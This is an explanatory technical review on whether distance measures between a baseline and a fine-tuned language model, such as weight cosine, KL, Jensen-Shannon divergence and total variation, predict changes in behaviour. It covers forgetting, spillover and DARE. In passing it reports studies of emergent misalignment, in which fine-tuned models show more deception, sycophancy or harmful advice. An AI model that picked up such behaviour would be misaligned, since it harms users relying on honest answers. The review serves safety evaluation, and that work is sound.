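# Does distance from the baseline model predict how far fine-tuning moves behaviour?

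## The question, the measures and what counts as a prediction

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a much larger body of data. Developers use it to make a general language model follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write in a company's house style. It often changes other behaviour too. A model trained to answer chemistry questions may get worse at programming, and a model trained on insecure code may start to give harmful advice on everyday matters, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

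To find such side effects, the developer has to test the fine-tuned model for accuracy, refusal, honesty and whatever else matters for its use, often with thousands of prompts and a second model to grade the answers. It takes far less work to compute how far the model has moved from the baseline model, meaning the model before this round of training. A script can compare two files of weights, or run both models on a few hundred texts and compare the results. If the distance is small, can the developer skip the tests? The question also matters legally. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, point out that the EU AI Act requires a renewed conformity assessment when a change alters a system's risk profile, so somebody has to decide which changes do.

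Few studies appear to directly test two popular measures, cosine similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence. Much of the evidence comes from related measures or from models compressed to save memory, and it applies to fine-tuning only by inference.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it computes these probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, and the two main methods differ in where the training answers come from.

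Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers that people or other models wrote in advance. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the quantity that SFT minimises as the average of

−log π(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is the example answer and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Minimising it makes the example answers more likely, including answers that the baseline model would almost never have produced.

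Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning lets the model write its own answers and then scores them. It minimises the average of

−A(x, y) · log π(y | x)

where y now comes from the model itself and A, the advantage, is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. RL therefore mostly shifts probability among answers that the model already gives some of the time.

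Either method can adjust all the weights or only a small add-on. The usual add-on, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an add-on of rank 32 holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used that rank to fine-tune eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to induce misalignment. In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the add-on reached the attention parts of only 16 of the 64 layers, and the model's behaviour hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest the limited reach as a possible explanation.

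### Distances in weights, activations and outputs

Comparing two models' weights requires no text, but comparing their activations or outputs requires running both models on the same texts. Activations are the vectors of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token, and outputs are the probabilities it produces at the end. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that the choice of inputs matters. Two models can look alike on easy inputs but differ on unfamiliar ones.

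Weights and activations are both lists of numbers, so the same formulas serve for either. The Euclidean distance between vectors u and v is the length of the straight line between them:

d(u, v) = √ Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

For u = (3, 4) and v = (6, 8) it is √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths and keeps only the angle:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. The two measures can disagree about which pair lies further apart. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a Euclidean distance of 5 and a cosine of exactly 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) are only 1.41 apart but have the lower cosine.

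Outputs are probabilities, and they call for other formulas. Suppose that the next token can only be "yes" or "no", that the baseline model gives them probabilities p = (0.9, 0.1), and that the fine-tuned model gives q = (0.6, 0.4). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by one of the distributions:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

In this example, the forward KL, KL(p || q), which puts the baseline first, is 0.9 · ln(1.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.25) = 0.226 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The reverse, KL(q || p), is 0.311 nats, so the order matters. KL also has no upper limit, and the forward KL is infinite if the fine-tuned model gives zero probability to a token that the baseline model sometimes uses.

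Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both features by comparing each distribution with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m)

In the example, m = (0.75, 0.25) and the JSD is 0.063 nats. JSD is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), which it reaches when the two models share no possible token. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) chose JSD over KL in *Sparse but Critical* for these reasons, and because programs that generate text often cut off unlikely tokens, which can leave KL undefined.

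Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

In the example it is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The fine-tuned model says "no" 30 percentage points more often.

Each of these output measures applies to a single token position, and researchers usually report an average over many. They give both models the same preceding text at every position, so that a difference at one token does not affect the comparison at later ones. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used text from the baseline model or from a natural source, whereas the Qwen team used answers written by the RL-trained model. Two average divergences with the same name can therefore be computed on different kinds of text.

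### What counts as a change in behaviour

Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behaviour as any property of a model or its answers that a metric B can score, such as accuracy or refusal rate. The change is then

ΔB = B(fine-tuned) − B(baseline)

and a behavioural shift has occurred when the size of ΔB exceeds a threshold that somebody fixed beforehand to suit the use. They give an invented example of a medical assistant that should tell users to call for help in an emergency. It does so 85% of the time at first and 90% after fine-tuning. With a threshold of 10 points, that is no shift. A later change to its prompt brings the rate down to 20%, which is one.

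A score of this kind includes a fixed set of prompts, a way of generating answers and a way of grading them. Domingues and colleagues, for instance, generated ten answers to each open-ended prompt, had two other models grade them from 0 to 100, and counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. The misalignment rate depends on that cut-off. A claim that a distance predicts behaviour change refers to a score like this, and three choices about the score affect whether the claim is true.

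One choice is whether to keep the sign of each change. If a model loses 60 questions out of 1,000 that it used to answer correctly and gains 60 others, its accuracy stays the same even though 12% of its results have changed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count losses and gains separately. They also subtract the changes expected by chance, since two models that guess independently on two-option questions will appear to "forget" a quarter of them. On four-option questions, a model with 70% accuracy before and after training should go from right to wrong on about 3% of questions by chance. How often two models can disagree also depends on their error rates. If each is wrong on 5% of the questions, they can disagree on at most 10% of them.

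The distances above can show that answers moved, but not whether they improved. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) examined this in quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision. Among copies of a Qwen model that had not visibly degraded, it reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between KL and the amount of disagreement with the original, but the link between KL and better or worse scores was weak and varied by task. Across the whole set, higher KL did go with lower scores, mainly because of the badly damaged copies, where a large movement was nearly always harmful. Fine-tuning aims to improve something, so there is less reason to expect a large movement to be harmful.

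Studies can also measure either one behaviour or an average over many. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination. They also gave every fine-tuned model the short test that most studies of emergent misalignment use, which yields one overall rate. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A distance could therefore predict the overall rate well and still fail to predict a change in deception.

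The remaining choice is between raw change and change as a share of the room left. A behaviour that already appears in 60% of answers cannot rise by more than 40 points. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide by the headroom:

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. A rise from 5% to 25%, also 20 points, gives 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. Zero means no change, 1 means every answer now shows the behaviour, and a negative value means the model has become better behaved. The correction matters most for deception, which the models showed in 46% to 70% of cases before any fine-tuning. But a fall from 80% back to 60% gives −0.20 / 0.20 = −1, twice the size of the rise it undoes, so the formula works better for studies that expect increases than for those with a mixture of rises and falls. Two studies can rank the same models differently just because one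 divided by the headroom and the other did not.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Distance predicts behaviour change" can mean that a small distance guarantees a small change. A developer needs this guarantee to skip the tests, and one counterexample refutes it. Total variation provides such a guarantee under narrow conditions. If the average total variation between the two models' distributions over whole answers is 0.02, the rate of any yes-or-no property of those answers, on those prompts, can differ by at most 2 percentage points. But researchers usually measure single tokens, and small differences add up over an answer. A total variation of 0.01 at each of 200 tokens gives a limit of 2 on the difference in probability, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

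The guarantee also fails if the model always takes its most likely token rather than sampling. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the answer reverses. Behaviour over long texts can also change when the distributions at most token positions barely do. The Qwen team found JSD near zero at more than 98% of token positions in one RL-trained model, although its performance differed significantly from the baseline model's.

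The converse claim, that a large distance implies a large change in behaviour, would justify an alarm whenever the distance is high. Klabunde and colleagues explain that this fails for activations because two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar internal states. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) reports that the geometry of the activations reorganised substantially in three models during fine-tuning, while the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed near its noise level of 2% to 3%. The finding is specific to refusal, and a rate that low had almost no room to fall, but it shows that a large internal change need not appear in the score a tester is watching.

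The weakest reading concerns only how models rank: if one fine-tuned model lies further from the baseline model than another, its behaviour has usually changed more. This can be true even when the guarantee and its converse both fail, because a tendency allows exceptions. It would help a developer with twenty fine-tuned models and time to test five, but someone with a single model could not use it to judge whether 0.06 nats is a lot. Most of the published evidence is of this statistical kind, so it cannot by itself justify skipping tests.

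### Forecasts and redescriptions

One can measure distance from the baseline model only once a fine-tuned model exists. In this literature, "predicts" usually means that two measurements, both taken after training, correlate across a set of models. Such a correlation can still save effort, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that one can also track KL during training. A forecast from the training data and the baseline model alone would be more useful, since it could prevent a bad run, but it is a different and harder task. In Domingues and colleagues' study, knowing the dataset was not enough to predict its effect. They used the same thirteen datasets and training settings for all eight models, yet the average shift on the headroom scale ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size.

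Output divergences raise a further difficulty because a model's behaviour consists of its outputs, so a divergence between outputs already describes behaviour. Researchers have not settled whether to treat it as the distance or as the change in behaviour to be predicted. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, counts the share of answers that flipped between right and wrong as a distance, alongside KL. Klabunde and colleagues class JSD, disagreement and difference in accuracy together as measures of how models differ in output. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for measures that compare activations, treats the difference in outputs as the thing to be explained. Its test, as described in *From Layers to Networks* (2026), takes classifiers that differ only in their random starting point and correlates the similarity of their activations with the JSD between their predicted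 probabilities. These are not pairs of baseline and fine-tuned models, so a strong correlation there would not settle the question for fine-tuning.

Felicio's measurements show that the relation between distance and behaviour can be close to a restatement. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, the median ratio of the share of positions where the most likely token changed to the total variation on the same text was about 1.05. Someone with a reported total variation can use this ratio to estimate how many token choices changed, but it isn't evidence that total variation predicts anything beyond the text on which it was measured.

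An output divergence counts as a predictor when the outcome is measured on other inputs or is a property the divergence doesn't already capture, such as whether the new answers are harmful. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues) meets this condition because it measures KL on prompts from the new task and forgetting on unrelated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on such training methods, calls the result surprising for that reason. Distances between weights or activations avoid this circularity because they don't measure outputs, but evidence is needed that they relate to behaviour at all.

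### How to judge a predictor

Studies mostly report one of two statistics. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ (actual − fitted)² / Σ (actual − mean)²

Suppose three fine-tuned models lost 2, 4 and 9 points of accuracy, and a curve based on distance gives 3, 4 and 8. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared deviations of the actual losses from their mean add up to 26, so R² is 1 − 2/26, or about 0.92. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL predicted forgetting well, with an R² of 0.96 in a small image-classifying network and 0.71 in language models, using quadratic curves for both.

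Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) ignores the sizes and compares two orderings of n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models stand in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 by distance and 1, 3, 2, 4 by behaviour change, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A ρ of 1 means that the orders agree perfectly, even if the furthest model changed fifty times as much as the next. It fits the claim about ranking, and R² comes closer to what someone needs who wants to estimate the size of a change.

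A high value of either can mislead. Felicio cautions that with a dozen points across a hundredfold or thousandfold range of KL, almost any smoothly rising relation will produce an R² near 1. The better test is to fix the curve first and then try it on data not used to fit it. When Felicio did this with computer code, the ratio between total variation and changed tokens held for all eight models, while each of three predictions about KL failed for at least half of them.

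The choice of models in the sample matters just as much. Within a single training run, both the distance and the behaviour change tend to grow with the number of steps, so nearly any distance will correlate with nearly any change. Such a correlation could reflect only the length of training, which the developer already knows. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that worked regardless of training method and settings. If SFT and RL produce different amounts of forgetting at the same distance, distance alone cannot explain the forgetting, however well it fits each method separately. Correlations also tend to weaken when researchers pool more varied models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between KL and loss on other tasks across all its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit.

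A developer who wants to set a cut-off needs more than a stable ranking, because a given distance must also correspond to a similar amount of change in each model. In Felicio's data, the number of changed token choices at a given KL varied about fourfold across combinations of model and text. A threshold set on one combination could therefore allow about four times as many changed choices on another.

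## Distance between weights

The distance between two models' weights is computed without any text, so it is the same whichever prompts the developer cares about. Behaviour does depend on the prompts, and the effect of an update depends on its direction as well as its length. Two updates of equal length can therefore change a model's answers by very different amounts.

### Why weight cosine stays near 1

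Treat the baseline model's weights as one long vector W, and the change made by fine-tuning as a second vector Δ. Suppose that Δ is perpendicular to W and 1% as long. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights is then

cos(W, W + Δ) = 1 / √(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995

If a fine-tuning update Δ is perpendicular to the baseline weights and 1% as long, the cosine similarity between the baseline and fine-tuned weights is 1.000 to three decimal places. An update ten times as long still gives 0.995. The opposite update, −Δ, gives exactly the same cosine as Δ, but if a small Δ makes the model refuse more often, −Δ should make it refuse less often. Euclidean distance doesn't distinguish the two updates either, because they have the same length.

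*HuRef* (2023) traces a language model to its base model using the direction of the weight vector, which it reports hardly changes during further pretraining, SFT or RL from human feedback once pretraining has converged. Alpaca, Vicuna and the medical model medAlpaca, which all descend from LLaMA-7B, keep a high weight cosine with it, while independently pretrained models have a cosine near zero with it. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) used another similarity between weight matrices to classify 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models without error, despite six kinds of further training. A measure that changes so little during training is good for establishing ancestry, but for the same reason it is likely to reflect little of how training changed the model's answers.

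A comparison restricted to one behaviour can be more sensitive. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models only by a vector associated with refusal. The vector's similarity to the original model's vector stayed above 0.9 after ordinary fine-tuning or quantization but fell to around 0.5 when a modification broke the model's safety training. The similarity between unrelated models was near zero.

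Another option is to compare two updates with each other, without using W. *GRRR* (2026) does this for models that went through SFT and then RL, using the part of each update that rotates the baseline weight matrices. The RL update was almost perpendicular to the SFT update. *GRRR* notes that this alone proves little, because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. For two random updates to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the cosine is typically around 1/4,096, or 0.00024. However, SFT and RL updates trained separately from the same baseline model were substantially more aligned, so the order of training affects an update's direction. The angle does not show whether two perpendicular updates also change different behaviours.

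### From weights to output probabilities

For small updates, there is a formula that links a change in weights to the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. Write θ for the baseline weights and p(y) for the probability of an output y. The logarithm of the new probability is approximately

ln p_new(y) ≈ ln p(y) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, a list of how fast ln p(y) rises as each weight increases, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes themselves change. The forward KL is the average of ln p(y) − ln p_new(y) over outputs drawn from the baseline model, so

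KL ≈ −E[g]ᵀΔ − ½ ΔᵀE[H]Δ

where E means that average. Probabilities always add up to 1, so a change in the weights cannot raise or lower their total. It follows that E[g] is zero and that E[H] equals −E[ggᵀ]. The matrix E[ggᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix, F, and the result is

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

*Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) gives the formula with an additional average over inputs. The error shrinks with the cube of the update's length, so the formula is reliable only close to the baseline model. At this level of approximation, forward and reverse KL are equal.

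Take a model with two weights and

F = diag(100, 0.01)

which means that the outputs are sensitive to the first weight and almost indifferent to the second. A step of 0.1 along the first axis gives ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5 nats. A step of 1 along the second gives ½ · 0.01 · 1² = 0.005 nats. The second step is ten times as long and has a hundredth of the effect. For steps of equal length, the KL would differ by a factor of 10,000.

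F also depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. If a weight matters only when the model reads French, its entry in F is zero for a set of English prompts and may be large for French ones. The same update then has a different KL divergence on each set, although its length is the same. A developer who knew F for every relevant set of prompts could weight the distance accordingly. But F has one entry for each pair of weights, which is 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so in practice people use approximations.

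Some large weight changes leave a network's function exactly the same. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns six times its input whether the weights are (1, 6) or (6, 1). These two settings are 7.07 apart and have a cosine similarity of only 0.32. Larger networks allow many similar rearrangements, such as swapping two internal units along with all their connections. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a swap, but the example shows that a large weight distance does not always imply a large change in function.

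### Spillover onto other inputs

Developers usually want fine-tuning to change some answers and leave the rest alone. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions this is impossible, however close the new weights are to the old ones. They define spillover on a set of other inputs as half the average squared change in the model's output:

spillover = ½ E[ (f_new(x) − f_old(x))² ]

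For simplicity, take a model f that outputs a single number. The gradient of its output at each training example lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The tangent space of the fine-tuning examples is the set of all directions formed by combining these gradients. With 32 examples and a million weights, it is a 32-dimensional subspace of a million-dimensional space. The first step of gradient descent lies inside this subspace, and if the weights move only a little, later steps stay almost entirely within it.

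Tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how strongly movements within that slice affect the other inputs. Let K be the average of gₓgₓᵀ over those inputs, where gₓ is now the gradient of the output at input x. Then

γ² = the smallest value of vᵀKv over all directions v of length 1 in the tangent space

If γ is above zero, every direction available to the fine-tuning changes the outputs on the other inputs to some extent.

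The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model, f(x) = θ · x, where the gradient at an input is the input itself:

1. Let r be the list of gaps between the model's present outputs on the fine-tuning examples and the desired ones. Fine-tuning has to close these gaps.
2. Gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the total update Δ lies in their tangent space.
3. Let σ be the largest change in the training outputs, taken together as a vector, that an update of length 1 can cause. An update that closes all the gaps must then have a length of at least ‖r‖/σ.
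4. The spillover equals ½ ΔᵀKΔ. Because Δ lies in the tangent space, this is at least ½ γ²‖Δ‖², and therefore at least ½ (γ‖r‖/σ)².

Suppose the only training example is (1, 0) and its output has to rise by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights by (1, 0), an update of length 1. The output for the input (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6, which gives a spillover of 0.18, equal to the lower bound. The output for the input (0, 1) doesn't change, so its spillover is 0. The same weight distance can therefore produce different amounts of spillover, depending on which inputs are measured.

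The expression ½ ΔᵀKΔ has the same form as the Fisher approximation, but uses squared changes in output instead of KL. The theorem adds a proof that fitting the examples forces Δ to be long enough, and to lie in the right directions, for the effect to appear elsewhere. In the general case, the spillover is at least c(γ‖r‖/σ)², where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

The proof assumes that the fine-tuning examples are few compared with the number of weights and that their gradients are clearly distinct. It also assumes that training uses squared loss and gradient descent with small steps, and converges to weights that fit the examples. Finally, the gaps must be small enough that the weights move only slightly, and the gradients must change slowly during training. These last two conditions limit the errors that arise because the tangent space shifts during training and because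 a non-linear model doesn't respond to an update in exact proportion.

The result is a lower bound, so a small γ doesn't show that a model is safe. Because γ refers to the least harmful direction, it can be close to zero even when the actual update has a large effect. Awasthi and colleagues note that the bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because a larger tangent space is more likely to contain a harmless direction.

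To test the idea, they trained small models on a mixture of two artificial populations, A and B. They then changed the target outputs for a few examples from A, fine-tuned on those, and measured how far the outputs on B moved. The inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the two populations shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples and averages over 40 trials, spillover changed as follows:

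| Model | No shared directions | All six shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| One attention layer with a small network on top | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

That is roughly a 60-fold rise in the linear model and a 24-fold rise in the other. The experiments used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, so the pattern appeared under conditions slightly different from those the proof assumes.

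Awasthi and colleagues found that spillover grew with distance when they increased the spread of population B around the same mean, which moved its inputs further from the training examples on average. This is expected for a linear model, because doubling an input doubles the effect of any weight change on its output. The result refutes, as a general rule, the natural guess that inputs far from the training examples are safer, but the researchers tested only one way of being far away.

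They also added a penalty on the distance between the new and old weights, using the attention model and 100 fine-tuning examples. The penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. This is evidence that a small weight distance doesn't guarantee low spillover, though it leaves open whether a penalty reduces spillover by a useful amount.

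### Tests on language models

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap could help explain emergent misalignment, but say that confirming this would take a more detailed study of real language models. The theorem doesn't apply directly to these models because developers normally train them with log-probability loss rather than squared loss, often on thousands of examples, and may stop before the model fits every example. The more basic point about direction should still apply, since the Fisher approximation holds for any sufficiently small update to a model with smooth output probabilities.

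In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a single weight of Mistral-7B to zero. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. In five other models, zeroing two of the largest weights had no measurable effect. Gemma-2-9B, for example, went from 85.9% to 85.8%. Earlier researchers had found the critical Mistral weight by looking for spikes in the activations, whereas Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights in the other models by size alone. These experiments deleted weights rather than fine-tuning them, but they show that a language model can be far more sensitive to changes in some weights than in others.

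In the same study, Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%. When they instead trained 4,096 weights chosen at random from the layers where most of the largest ones lie, accuracy rose to 64.18%. Training only the 100 largest weights lowered accuracy to 25.30%. The comparison matches the number of trained weights but not the length of the update, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of direction. It does show that the number of weights changed is a poor guide to the outcome.

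In *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), Yu, Yu and colleagues tested how much of a fine-tuning update they could remove before performance dropped. Their method, DARE, takes the difference between the weights of an SFT model and those of its baseline, sets a random share p of the entries to zero, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p at 90%, the models largely kept their performance. At 99%, the 70-billion-parameter version of WizardMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, still did well, but the 7- and 13-billion versions failed.

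This works because multiplying the remaining changes compensates for the deleted ones. Each unit in a network sums contributions from many weights. If nine in ten of the changes are removed at random and the rest are multiplied by ten, the expected sum stays the same, and with enough weights the random errors mostly cancel. The cosine similarity between the activations of the original fine-tuned model and those of the thinned one stayed above 0.95 at every layer.

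DARE can change an update's length and direction a great deal while barely changing the model's scores. When it removes 90% of the entries at random and multiplies the rest by ten, the update becomes about √10, or 3.2, times as long, and its cosine with the original update is about 0.32. Without the multiplication, the cosine is the same, but the update is only about 0.32 times as long as the original. The model is then closer to the baseline but performs worse. Yu and colleagues found that dropping even 30% or 40% of the entries without rescaling noticeably reduced performance.

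The length of an update still matters when its direction is fixed. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.70 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the smallest 70% of the changes to its weights were removed. Multiplying the remaining changes by 1/0.3 made the update 3.3 times as long without changing its direction, and the score fell to 0.37.

DARE worked when individual weights had changed by no more than about 0.002. It failed when Yu and colleagues applied it to WizardCoder-Python-13B using Llama-2-13b as the baseline model instead of the closer Code Llama. Many of the differences then exceeded 0.01, and dropping just 10% of them reduced the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.41 to 0. The tests of DARE covered instruction following, mathematics and programming, along with language understanding for smaller models, so they do not establish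 that refusal or honesty would survive the same treatment.

The strongest evidence in favour of weight distance comes from a much larger experiment. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from twelve baseline models and ten datasets. They correlated how far the weights in each layer had moved with the overall gain in accuracy. The correlation was positive and strongest about 60% of the way through the network, where it held across all the models. The weights changed most in the upper layers, but those changes correlated less well with the gain. A single distance for the whole model gives the upper layers the most influence, so it may lose some of the information that predicts the gain.

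This result supports the claim about ranking for one kind of behaviour change, improvement on benchmarks. An average gain can hide losses on particular tasks or in safety. The models may also have learned more from some datasets, which would have both moved the weights further and raised the scores. Harada and colleagues also found that training data to which the baseline model already assigned high probability tended to produce larger gains, and this predictor can be measured without a fine-tuned model.

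If weight distance explained side effects in general, it should also help to explain why RL often causes less forgetting than SFT, but measurements of how much each method changes the weights conflict. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged in a range of public models, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of weights had changed in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined, whether the version was trained with SFT or RL. The total change from RL was slightly smaller than in one SFT version and comparable to that in another.

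Numerical precision could explain part of the conflict, because software that stores weights in 16 bits can round a tiny change to zero. The models and training runs also differed. The share of changed weights is a weak basis for prediction anyway, because changing a hundred weights can ruin a model and DARE can discard nine-tenths of an update without harm. Shenfeld and colleagues tested measures of weight change alongside KL and found that KL tracked forgetting more closely.

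### Whether penalties on weight change help

Against all this, a practitioner can reply that keeping the weights close to the baseline does reduce forgetting. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives both a reason and a test. The reason again involves curvature. Near a point where the baseline model already does well on an old task, the loss on that task has almost no slope, so the effect of a small update is approximately

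change in loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H now contains the second derivatives of the old task's loss. Movement along sharply curved directions does the damage. Computing H or F for a large model costs too much, so the method uses a substitute. It splits each baseline weight matrix into perpendicular directions, ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and penalises changes within the top 768. Other changes remain free. The substitute is only partial: in the first attention layer of the three models examined, a block covering the top 5% captured about 20% of the sensitivity measured with Fisher information.

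The test trained models on mathematics and then scored them on six benchmarks of other abilities, including general knowledge, instruction following and safety. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| | Baseline | Plain SFT | SFT with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on mathematics | 36.53 | 37.81 | 39.20 |
| Average on other benchmarks | 54.08 | 52.66 | 53.41 |
| Instruction following | 64.23 | 54.48 | 58.32 |
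| Safety | 73.00 | 70.30 | 70.45 |
| Truthfulness | 66.37 | 62.43 | 61.40 |

The penalty roughly halved the average drop on the other benchmarks, from 1.42 points to 0.67, and the model also improved more at mathematics. But safety fell almost as much as with plain SFT, and truthfulness was slightly lower. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average on other benchmarks rose with or without the penalty, so there was little forgetting to prevent.

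Protecting every direction turns the method into an ordinary penalty on Euclidean distance from the baseline weights. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that protecting too many directions limited how well the models adapted to the new task. This finding agrees with Awasthi and colleagues' advice to control the direction of an update as well as its size.

The benefit of such penalties supports the ranking claim when two models train on the same data, since the one whose weights move less in sensitive directions tends to forget less on average. That model can still forget, as the penalised Qwen model did when it lost almost six points on instruction following. The benefit doesn't support an alarm based on total distance, because the penalty lets the weights move far in any direction it doesn't protect.

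## Cosine similarity of activations

A developer can compare activations on the kind of prompt they care about, which a weight distance doesn't allow. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which often stays close to 1 after fine-tuning. It can be high even when the part of the activation that affects the answer has completely reversed.

### How the score is computed

The researcher runs the same text through both models, takes the activations at one layer and computes the cosine between the two vectors for each token. The score is an average over tokens and texts:

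score = mean of cos(h_baseline, h_fine-tuned)

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) computes the cosine separately for each token. *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) first averages the activations over each text and then takes one cosine per text, which can give a different answer. Suppose two tokens both have the activation (10, 0) in the baseline model, and fine-tuning changes them to (10, 3) and (10, −3). The cosine for each token is 0.958. Averaging first cancels the two changes, so the average is (10, 0) in both models and the cosine is 1.

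Averaging the cosines can also hide a change that affects only a few tokens. If five tokens out of 500 have a cosine of 0.5 and the rest have a cosine of 1, the average is 0.995. Yet according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the difference between the two models' activations on just the first few tokens of random text often reveals what the fine-tuning was for.

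Some researchers therefore use a single token. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that the last token of a prompt often holds the information most relevant to the next word, while an average over the prompt can dilute it. But a single vector isn't always more informative than an average. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated topics in Mamba, a type of model that keeps a running summary of the text. The final summaries had an average pairwise cosine of 0.9999, so they were nearly useless for telling the sentences apart. For averages of the same model's token outputs, the figure was 0.453.

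The choice of layer can matter even more. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) measured a cosine of about 1 in the first layers of BERT, an older language model, and lower values in higher layers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found a much steeper fall, from 0.987 at layer 1 to 0.489 at layer 28, after training with GRPO, a common RL method. Measuring only the first layer would suggest that RL had barely changed the model.

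### Why the score often stays near 1

An activation can contain a large component that is almost the same for every input. Suppose that this common part has a length of 10, and that a perpendicular part of length 1 carries the content of the text. If fine-tuning reverses the content part, the activation goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), and the cosine is

(10 · 10 − 1 · 1) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

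With the common part subtracted, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1. If only the direction of the content part changes, and not its length, the raw score cannot fall below 0.98. Two texts with unrelated content, meaning perpendicular content parts, would have a raw score of 100/101, or 0.99.

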